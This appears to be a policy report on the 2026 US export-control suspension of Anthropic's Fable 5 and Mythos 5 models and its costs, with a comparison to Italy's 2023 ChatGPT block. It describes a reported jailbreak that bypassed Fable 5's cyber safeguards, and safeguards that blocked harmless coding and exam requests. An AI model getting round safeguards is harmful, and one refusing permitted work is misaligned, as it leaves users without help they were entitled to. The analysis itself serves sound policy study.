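The administration made its most formal statement on the order in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee. BIS runs export controls for the Commerce Department. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing group. He did not describe the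 evaluation's findings.

### A license requirement by letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. BIS had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that this one required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under these rules, U.S. citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, but someone working in San Francisco on a temporary visa is. Giving that person controlled technology is a "deemed export", which the law treats like a shipment to the person's home country.

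An "is informed" letter takes effect at once and needs no public comment, and the government does not normally publish it. The 1993 executive order on cost estimates covers rules of general applicability, so it does not apply to a letter to one company. Kessler testified that the letter did not go through interagency review and that none was required. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but a letter can impose a license requirement without their approval. Officials from the White House and the Treasury took part in the calls, but no procedure required any of them to ask what the order would cost bystanders.

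Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) treats the second ground as the reason for the order, while Bloomberg reports that Lutnick gave no basis for it. Both descriptions are fair, since he named a risk but gave no evidence that it was likely.

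Both grounds were open to challenge. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process.

More basically, using Fable 5 may not involve an export at all. A user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but the model stays on those servers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

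The government could reply that access can transfer some of the technology, because a rival can put enormous numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers the government's position at least plausible on its face, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

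### Whether something narrower was possible

The regulation on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, so the simplest narrower order would have covered only those countries. It would have spared users in Britain, Canada and every other allied country. But it would have added little protection, because Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, and anyone evading that ban could probably have evaded a second one.

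Lutnick could more easily have exempted known organizations, as his letter of June 26 did for Mythos 5. That exemption also covered the foreign employees of approved organizations and of Anthropic. The administration had approved 111 recipients of the earlier Mythos model only weeks before, so officials already had much of the list on June 12. The dispute over the 50 added names gave them a reason to recheck the list, but not to block Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein warned that excluding foreign employees could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

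An order could also have required Anthropic to block the reported technique by a set date, instead of restricting users. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so most users could have kept working while the company built the fix. This resembles what eventually happened. But it would have left the bypass open for some days, and by Sacks's account officials had already asked for a fix and been refused. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for cases like this one. Export-control law lets officials decide who may receive a technology, but it is poorly suited to ordering a repair.

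Anthropic could hardly have complied more narrowly on the first evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that many customers reach Fable 5 through software other companies have built on it. Anthropic may know which company holds the account but not who typed the question. An American firm can employ a Canadian engineer whose coding tool sends requests to the model automatically. The order took effect immediately, and a single mistake could have led to criminal penalties.

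Anthropic could perhaps have restored service within a week or two to customers who could certify that only citizens and permanent residents would use it. Some companies that handle other controlled technology already keep such records. Anthropic has explained why it could not sort its users at once, but not whether it tried later. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) remarks in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but does not say which.

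Whatever Anthropic's motives were, officials could have predicted the shutdown, because a company that faces prosecution for serving one prohibited user, and can't identify that user, will usually cut off everyone. On any of the three calls, they could also have asked Anthropic how it would comply.

### How the controls were lifted

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, joined later rounds and met Lutnick. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Amodei took a less active role, which reduced the friction.

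The June 26 letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the department could choose who used it.

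On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter that Reuters saw, he listed three commitments by Anthropic. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives them as follows:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
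- to report malicious activity to the government

The department may impose the license requirement again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Anthropic also announced its own plans, which closely resemble the voluntary framework of June 2 and include early government access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. S&P Global reports that Kessler later told the House committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of a company that ignores the framework, and that the industry now knows this. The June 2 order still creates no licensing requirement, but a developer that declines to take part now has a reason to fear one under a different law.

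The Fable 5 suspension lasted nineteen days, but some Mythos 5 users lost access for longer. When the license requirement ended, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the approved American organizations and continued to discuss the other Glasswing partners with the government. Foreign partners therefore stayed cut off, and an estimate that stopped counting on July 1 would leave out their losses after that date.

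### What the order achieved

The clearest result is a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The 99 percent figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other techniques. The company also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. One of the draft scale's four criteria is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which was the point in dispute on June 12.

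CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", in Anthropic's words. The company says this judgment covers both the new safeguards and the old ones. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which other officials had considered inadequate. Only Anthropic has reported the judgment publicly, and it had an obvious interest in doing so. The judgment is also compatible with the order, because strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

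How much of this was due to the order depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and Anthropic regularly updates its classifiers, so it might have fixed the bypass within days anyway. If Amodei flatly refused to fix it, as Sacks says, more of this was due to the order. The order probably did speed up the work, since Anthropic could not sell its best model until the government was satisfied.

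The shutdown itself may have prevented attacks during those nineteen days, but nobody has publicly identified one. In a break-even analysis, the two sides would disagree mainly about how much the order reduced the probability of an attack. If other available models could do everything the bypass made possible, the reduction was close to zero. If the bypass gave access to Mythos-level abilities, or a foreign intelligence service was already using it, the reduction could have been large enough to justify a high cost.

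The evidence that would settle this is still unpublished, including the Amazon report, the NSA's assessment and CAISI's test results. The department never announced what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. On the day the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the technical and policy changes behind the decision as unclear. The public knows the text of the June 12 letter because Bloomberg obtained a copy. No government estimate of the order's cost to bystanders, from before or after it took effect, has become public.

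## What the nineteen-day suspension of Fable 5 cost

The most careful measurement of the order's cost comes from Hua's study of whether AI models that score higher on coding tests help developers finish more work. On SWE-Bench Pro, one such test, Fable 5 had scored 80 percent and Opus 4.8 had scored 69 percent. The suspension forced many people to switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on a date they had not chosen.

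### Finished code

The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Programmers propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and the change becomes part of the project when someone merges it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line naming the model that helped. Hua used these lines to identify the 297 Fable 5 users and a comparison group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua then measured the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

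Hua used difference-in-differences, with a personal average for each developer and a separate effect for each calendar day. Hua measured how much higher the Fable 5 users' merge rate was, relative to the comparison group, in the three release days than during the suspension, then did the same for the two weeks after access returned. The estimated effect of having access is the simple average of these two differences.

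The estimated drop in the share of pull requests that went through within a week was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Fable 5 users opened about five pull requests a day on average, or 95 in nineteen days. By this estimate, losing the model kept about one of those 95 from going through within a week, or about four at the top of the interval.

Developers did not use Fable 5 for everything when they had it, which dilutes the estimate. Hua corrects for this and estimates 2.7 points for each pull request that used the model, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

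Hua's placebo estimate of −2.6 points is larger in magnitude than the estimated effect, so the study can rule out a large loss but can't distinguish a small loss from none. The direction of the placebo result is mildly reassuring, though. If losing the model had disrupted people's work, their merge rate should have been lower during the suspension than before the release, but it was slightly higher relative to the comparison group.

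The main estimate counts every pull request equally, so a few very active developers have a large influence on it. An estimate that counts every developer equally is arguably more relevant, because collateral costs fall on people. That estimate was 3.7 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +12.9. Hua also weighted developers equally in an analysis of all their pull requests, including those that named no model, and got 3.6 points, with an interval from +0.1 to +7.1. This was the only statistically significant result among the many versions Hua ran, so it could easily be due to chance.

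A bigger problem is that the merge rate could hardly have changed much. Before the model came out, about 93 percent of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were already being merged within a week. Developers had merged their own work in 95 percent of the 2,019 pull requests that Hua checked in detail, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows mainly that the developer considered the work done, and someone who spent six hours on a change instead of four would look just as productive by this measure.

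The study also leaves out the weekend after the order, when disruption was probably worst. Hua excluded it because changes submitted just after a switch may contain code from before the switch. This makes sense for comparing two models, but the results miss anyone whose project broke down on Friday night and who repaired it by Monday. Coverage is also thin. Only about 1 percent of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and just 84 of the Fable 5 users opened any pull request with a Claude line during the suspension.

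Hua's second analysis gives more reason to believe the effect was small. It followed 1,208 developers through five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, and their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). These developers chose when to switch, so the comparison is more open to bias, but the interval is much narrower. Hua suspects that people mostly give AI tasks the older model could already do.

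Other suspensions may cause larger losses than this one. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few companies had built anything that depended on it, and Anthropic still offered a close substitute at a lower price. Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 to write a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and $25 for its Opus models, according to FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Customers who paid by the token got a somewhat less capable model at half the price, and an estimate of the loss should subtract that saving. Suspending every Claude model, or a model that companies had relied on for a year, could cost far more.

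### Where the users went

During the suspension, about 75 percent of the Fable 5 users' pull requests with a Claude label named Opus 4.8. This figure excludes anyone who switched to another company's model, since their pull requests would have no Claude label. But 6.7 percent of all the pull requests these developers opened during the suspension had a Claude label, down from 16.5 percent in the three release days and the same as before Fable 5 came out. Most of the developers seem to have gone back to their earlier habits.

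Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of AI models, gives a wider view. *Quantitative Analysis*, an online study of that traffic, published the weekly share of tokens users sent to each company's models. GLM is the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai. The table below combines some of the other companies.

| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
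|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 points of share that Anthropic lost after launch week. But the other four Chinese companies together lost 8.5 points over the same period, so GLM may have drawn most of its new traffic from them. The share data do not track individual customers, so they cannot show where that traffic came from. The figures are also rough. An older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so GLM's true starting share was nearer 2 percent than zero. The shares for the last two weeks also add up to only 95 to 97 percent.

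The daily figures are more informative, because GLM-5.2 arrived a few days after the order. From Saturday, June 13, to Monday, June 15, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had no traffic yet. GLM's total was 36 to 50 billion tokens a day, below its usual level. It jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new model, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. The timing fits the release better than the order, although two of the three days before the jump fell on a weekend and companies need time to change suppliers.

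GLM-5.2 had plenty of appeal apart from the suspension. It came second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long coding tasks, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, and its license let anyone download it and use it commercially. The order also gave Z.ai a sales pitch. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes a company post contrasting Z.ai's approach with frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable".

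The move toward Chinese models had also begun months earlier. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies had sent more than 30 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since February 8, up from 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. At Vercel, which routes AI requests for business applications, DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May alone, according to the company's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026). The trend continued after Fable 5 came back. By mid-July, Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter, up from the top four in the week of the order, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

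Even without GLM-5.2, the estimate of Anthropic's loss would depend on the baseline. OpenRouter handled about 32 trillion tokens in the last full week of June, and Anthropic's models received 5.6 trillion of them. Anthropic would have received 6.6 trillion if it had kept its share from launch week, but curiosity about a new model had raised that share. If it had kept its share from the week before launch, it would have received 6.1 trillion. The shortfall is therefore either 1 trillion or half a trillion tokens a week, before subtracting the traffic GLM-5.2 would have won anyway. Even with this shortfall, Anthropic's OpenRouter traffic was about a fifth higher at the end of June than before the launch.

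Spending followed a different pattern from token volume because Anthropic's models cost much more. Anthropic's share of spending through Vercel was 65 percent in May, fell to 61 percent in June (Vercel, *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026), and returned to 65 percent in July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports that Fable 5 quickly grew to 13 percent of all spending after its return, second only to Opus 4.8. A temporary loss of sales would produce this dip and recovery, but the share had also been 61 percent in April, when nothing was suspended. Either way, these figures show little sign that customers stayed away afterward.

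### Whether the substitutes were less safe

People who moved to Opus 4.8 probably gave up little safety, since Anthropic itself sends requests there when Fable 5's safeguards block them. The concern is people who moved to models with weaker safeguards. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* quotes Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had read the Amazon report, as saying that models without Fable 5's guardrails often don't refuse a plain request to look for security bugs, so users don't need a bypass.

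GLM-5.2 could apparently do such work well. *Quantitative Analysis* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 detected software flaws better than Claude Code, on a score that rewards finding real flaws and penalizes false alarms. Because GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model, nobody could later withdraw it from an attacker. This weakens the case that the order protected anyone, but it doesn't show that the order caused more attacks, because GLM-5.2 would have been released anyway.

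For an honest programmer, a model that refuses less is more convenient, and the relevant dangers are insecure code and leaked data. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may keep its data more private than one that sends everything to Anthropic. A proper test would compare the code displaced users wrote, and where they sent their data, before and during the suspension. The evidence so far is about what the models can do, and includes little about what happened to the people who switched.

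### Defenders

On June 14, two days after the order, security specialists published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, asking the government to withdraw the order. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led the group. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security.

The signatories argued that defenders have to find and fix flaws in new and decades-old code before attackers find them. They wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order would take a good tool from defenders while foreign attackers kept theirs. They added that the Amazon researchers had only got Fable 5 to judge whether code was insecure, which any model must be able to do to write secure code. Other models could do the same. They concluded that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders without any real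 risk to justify it".

Zack Korman, a founder of the AI security company Embroidery, replied that these statements contradict each other. He argued that if GPT-5.5 and Kimi can do what Fable 5 does, defenders could have used them instead and lost little, and that if Fable 5 was much better, attackers would have gained from it too. He also pointed out that most defenders were outside Glasswing and never had access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, another security specialist, opposed the order but criticized some signatories for playing down abilities in Mythos that they had earlier called a threat. His criticism affects how far those signatories can be trusted.

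The contradiction is only partial, because a model can be better for defense without being much better for attack. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real, which helps a security team decide what to repair. He said only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully automated attack. On this view, losing Fable 5 hurt defenders more than it hindered attackers.

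Fable 5's own safeguards count against that view. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 passed routine defensive work, such as responding to break-ins and basic forensic analysis, to Opus 4.8. The open letter describes the protections as a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". Defenders whose requests were already going to Opus 4.8 before the order, and who used it afterward, lost little on those tasks. The loss was probably larger for the few organizations with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and it lasted longest for the foreign partners who stayed cut off after July 1.

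The letter was published two days into the suspension, so it could only predict harm, and it names no flaw that stayed open because of the order. Anthropic might be able to measure the loss because its Glasswing partners regained Mythos 5 at different times. It could compare how many flaws each partner found and fixed while only some had access. Partners with more urgent work might have regained access first, which would complicate the comparison.

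### The hurried safeguard

The new classifier, which Anthropic trained in less than three weeks, flagged harmless coding requests more often than the old one, but Anthropic did not say by how much. Users still got an answer to each flagged request, but it came from Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 already had many false positives before the order. These belong in the baseline, and the order accounts only for the increase that followed, for as long as it lasted. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. In a small test from the same period, seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless exam questions. It blocked 43, mostly in biology and medicine, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

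Two later updates reduced false positives. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent, but the classifier that flagged those requests was unrelated to the order. On September 1, it released Fable 5.1, and some users could expect roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The article does not identify the version Anthropic used for comparison.

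That omission matters because the effect of a 60 percent cut depends on the starting level. If the June classifier doubled the number of interruptions, a 60 percent cut from the new level would leave 80 percent of the original number. If it tripled them, the same cut would leave 120 percent. And if Anthropic measured the cut from the launch version, we can't tell from the figure how much interruptions rose in July and August. The extra interruptions may have lasted two months, more than three times as long as the suspension.

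The loss to each person was probably small, since Hua found little difference between the two models' finished code. But irritation can still drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

Anthropic might have built a similar classifier without an order, but more time would probably have made it more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update took several weeks, in which the company rewrote the rules in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. A company that can't sell its best product until officials are satisfied has a strong reason to block too much and correct it later.

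### Investors

On June 18, six days into the suspension, the forecasting company FutureSearch updated its predictions for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO). The table below gives its median forecasts, each followed in brackets by the range it considered 80 percent likely.

| | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the IPO | December 20, 2026 (September 2026 to May 2027) | December 15, 2026 (September 2026 to April 2028) |
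| Chance of an IPO before May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Company value 90 days after the IPO | $1.05 trillion ($750 billion to $1.60 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($627 billion to $1.84 trillion) |

The median forecasts barely moved, and FutureSearch attributed the rise in value to SpaceX's successful share sale. The bad outcomes got worse because Anthropic would have to warn investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and regulators' questions about that warning might delay Anthropic's own share sale. Forecast revenue hardly changed because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models.

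When FutureSearch reran the forecast on July 1, the low end of the value range had recovered to about $720 billion. The order had lowered it by $123 billion, and lifting the order restored $93 billion, about three-quarters of the drop. The remaining $30 billion roughly measures what FutureSearch thought the precedent might cost investors if things went badly. It is not an expected loss, and adding it to lost sales would double-count some of the money, since a company's value depends on its future sales.

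Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the median forecast made during the suspension, so the delay that FutureSearch feared did not happen. The forecast of the company's value cannot be checked until February 2027, 90 days after the sale.

Even then, the share price will be weak evidence of the order's effect, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without the order, and much else has changed since June. A high price could mean either that the order did no damage or that good news outweighed the damage.

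FutureSearch's forecasts also show how hard it is to predict the length of a suspension. On June 18 its median forecast for Fable 5's return was July 22, or forty days offline. An official who multiplied users' daily losses by forty would have estimated about twice the actual total, even if the daily figure was correct.

### What each estimate covers

| Cost | Best estimate | Quality of the evidence | Not measured |
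|---|---|---|---|
| Less finished code | Merge rate 1.4 points lower without Fable 5 (interval from 4.3 lower to 1.4 higher) | Fair: a good comparison group, but an outcome that could hardly change | Extra hours, the first weekend, private projects, work other than coding |
| Customers lost to rivals | 0.5 to 1 trillion OpenRouter tokens a week, including any that GLM-5.2 would have won anyway | Weak: no comparison group, and a rival's release in the same days | Customers who buy directly from Anthropic |
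| Less safe substitutes | No figure | Very weak: expert remarks and tests of what the models can do | Security of the code and data that moved |
| Weaker cyber defense | No figure; probably small for Fable 5 and larger for Mythos 5 | Weak: predictions by specialists who disagree | Flaws that defenders found or fixed late |
| Harmless requests blocked after the return | An increase of unknown size, for perhaps two months | Weak: Anthropic's own statements, without a rate | False positives just before and after the new classifier |
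| Losses to investors | Low-end company value down $123 billion during the suspension and about $30 billion after it | Weak: one company's forecasts | What the shares would have sold for without the order |

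## Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

Researchers have measured the effects of Italy's earlier block of ChatGPT much more thoroughly than those of the Fable 5 suspension. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to cut off Italian users for four weeks. Several teams studied the effects, and they disagree about whether the block did much harm and who suffered from it.

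All of this evidence describes an early stage of AI use. Italy blocked ChatGPT four months after its release. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* cites an OpenAI figure of about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, whereas more than a billion people use AI today. Developers in 2023 mostly pasted questions into a chat window and copied out the answers, while tools like Claude Code now write and submit whole code changes. A similar block today would affect more people and more of their work, though they would also have more substitutes.

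### What the authority ordered

On March 20, 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The Italian authority, known as the Garante, learned of this from the press and opened an investigation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, gives four grounds for the block:

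- OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

The Garante's president signed the order alone on March 30, as an urgent measure, and the authority's board ratified it nine days later. The order temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy and took effect as soon as the company received it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It did not require OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on March 31.

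It is not clear why the block could not wait. OpenAI had already fixed the bug, and the other problems dated from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 or earlier. In a mailing-list post that Benedetto (2023) quotes, the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the authority had not explained the urgency in its order. Waiting would have done some harm, since each week OpenAI collected more conversations and probably gained more underage users. But the authority could have given the company a few days to respond first.

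### How ChatGPT came back

OpenAI offered to meet on April 3, and its managers spoke with the authority by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. ChatGPT could return once OpenAI had met seven of them, which it had to do by April 30. It reopened the service on April 28 with these changes:

- a public explanation of how it used personal data to train its models
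- a form for objecting to that use or asking OpenAI to delete data
- a form that let users keep their conversations out of training
- a new legal basis for training, "legitimate interest", which does not depend on a contract with the user
- an age check for new and existing users

OpenAI still had no reliable way to correct false statements about people, and told the authority it was researching the problem. The age check asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm that they were over 13. Users under 18 also had to say that a parent had agreed. A ten-year-old could lie, so the check did little on its own to keep young children out. The forms were more useful, and they also helped people the block had not affected. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that all European users could opt out of training.

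The authority could have ordered these changes without a block, because the GDPR, the European data protection law, gives it a separate power to set conditions and deadlines. It used that power on April 11. But the block probably made OpenAI move faster. The company met the seven conditions for reopening in seventeen days, while the other two, which were due after ChatGPT's return, went less smoothly. The authority had required OpenAI to agree with it on an information campaign beforehand, but OpenAI ran the campaign, which consisted of newspaper notices and an interview, without doing so. On September 29, OpenAI named a company to verify users' ages, one day before that system was supposed to start. However, the seven conditions mostly required new texts and forms, which are easier to produce than a national campaign or a working age check.

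In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case should have passed to Ireland's data protection authority, which had become OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The judgment concerned which authority could fine OpenAI in 2024, so it does not settle whether the 2023 block was justified.

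### The 50 percent drop

Three weeks after the block began, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published the first estimate of its cost, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They used difference-in-differences to compare 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 percent for two business days and then recovered.

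"Output" here means releases, finished versions of a program that other people can install. The drop appeared only among developers who listed a company or other organization on their profile. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of them published a release, and the block reduced that by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The sample had roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the relative drop of about 10 to 90 percent.

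Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured total activity and two narrower counts of coding work, and none of these changed significantly. For developers without an organization, no measure changed significantly. A delayed release is a real loss, but most of the work behind it may have continued as usual. If a developer published on Thursday instead of Tuesday, the release came two days late, but the week's output was not cut in half.

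### The larger study by the same economists

Their 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the earlier one. It covers more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison group, and compares the Monday to Thursday just before the block with the same four days of the following week. Its main outcome is whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day.

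Overall, developers' output did not change significantly. They closed about a third fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for improvements, though from a low level. Surprisingly, less experienced developers, whom the paper defines as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became 1.9 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23 percent. A measure of how many of their proposed code changes were accepted also rose by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.6 percent.

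Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been misleading beginners. They cite an experiment in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Losing such a tool could plausibly help someone who can't spot its mistakes. They also mention a simpler possibility, that ChatGPT was a distraction. Models have improved so much since then that the first explanation would be a poor guide to the effect of a block today.

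The gain is uncertain. The paper tests many outcomes, which makes false positives likely. After a correction for this, the result for accepted changes remains strong, but the one for output is weak. The block also began a week before Easter, so the economists ran a placebo test on the same part of 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist. They found the results reassuring because none of the output or acceptance estimates was statistically significant. But the placebo estimate for less experienced developers' output was 1.6 points, almost as large as the 1.9 points for the block, and the placebo estimate for accepted changes was about half the size of the real one. Some of the apparent gain may therefore reflect how less experienced Italian developers usually behave before Easter.

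The two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest, since neither found a significant change in total activity. They differ mainly in the outcome measured. The 2023 paper emphasizes releases, which are rare, while the 2024 paper uses a much broader measure that a delayed release barely changes. The samples also differ. The 50 percent drop was among people with an organization, and the 2024 paper's main results do not separate them from everyone else. The 2023 estimate covers the two days when disruption was probably greatest, while the 2024 estimate averages over four days.

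The papers' results on experience point in a similar direction. In the 2023 paper, the drop in releases was clearest among people who had joined GitHub before 2016. In the 2024 paper, experienced developers changed little overall, but when the economists compared people working on the same project, experienced Italians were about 20 percent less likely to produce something on a given day.

### Four weeks instead of four days

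*Beyond Code* follows 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the block, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after. It measures productivity by counting the projects they started, the changes they saved and the changes they proposed each week. During the block, productivity in Italy averaged 6.4 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Italian developers averaged about six of these actions a week, so the loss was roughly one and a half actions per developer over the four weeks.

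The study also finds that Italians took up new programming languages 8.4 percent less often. The largest productivity losses it reports were among less experienced developers, the group that seemed to benefit in the 2024 paper. Bonabi, Bana and their colleagues argue that four days are too short to judge software work, which goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. A beginner might get more done for a few days without ChatGPT and then get stuck on a problem ChatGPT could have explained. The gain in the 2024 paper peaked on the second workday and then shrank, which fits this explanation. But the studies also use different countries and outcomes, so the longer window may not fully explain the different results. Rerunning one team's method over the other's dates would show how much the window matters.

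A longer window also has a weakness, because it leaves more time for other things in Italy to change. The study accounts for public holidays, but it can't account for every other change.

One of the study's results is hard to read as a cost of the block. After ChatGPT returned, Italians reviewed code, reported issues and joined discussions 9.6 percent more, which the study treats as a benefit of regaining access. But that increase is relative to the weeks before the block, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so restoring access should only have brought activity back to its earlier level. Perhaps the publicity attracted new users to ChatGPT, or developers caught up on discussions they had put off.

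### Ways around the block

The easiest way to keep using ChatGPT was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use, so they used Google searches for the topic instead. Italian searches were 52 points above their expected level on the first workday of the block and averaged 21 points above it over the week. These points are on Google's scale of relative interest and do not measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

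They also counted users of Tor, free software that hides where a person is connecting from. Ordinary use barely changed, but use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent.

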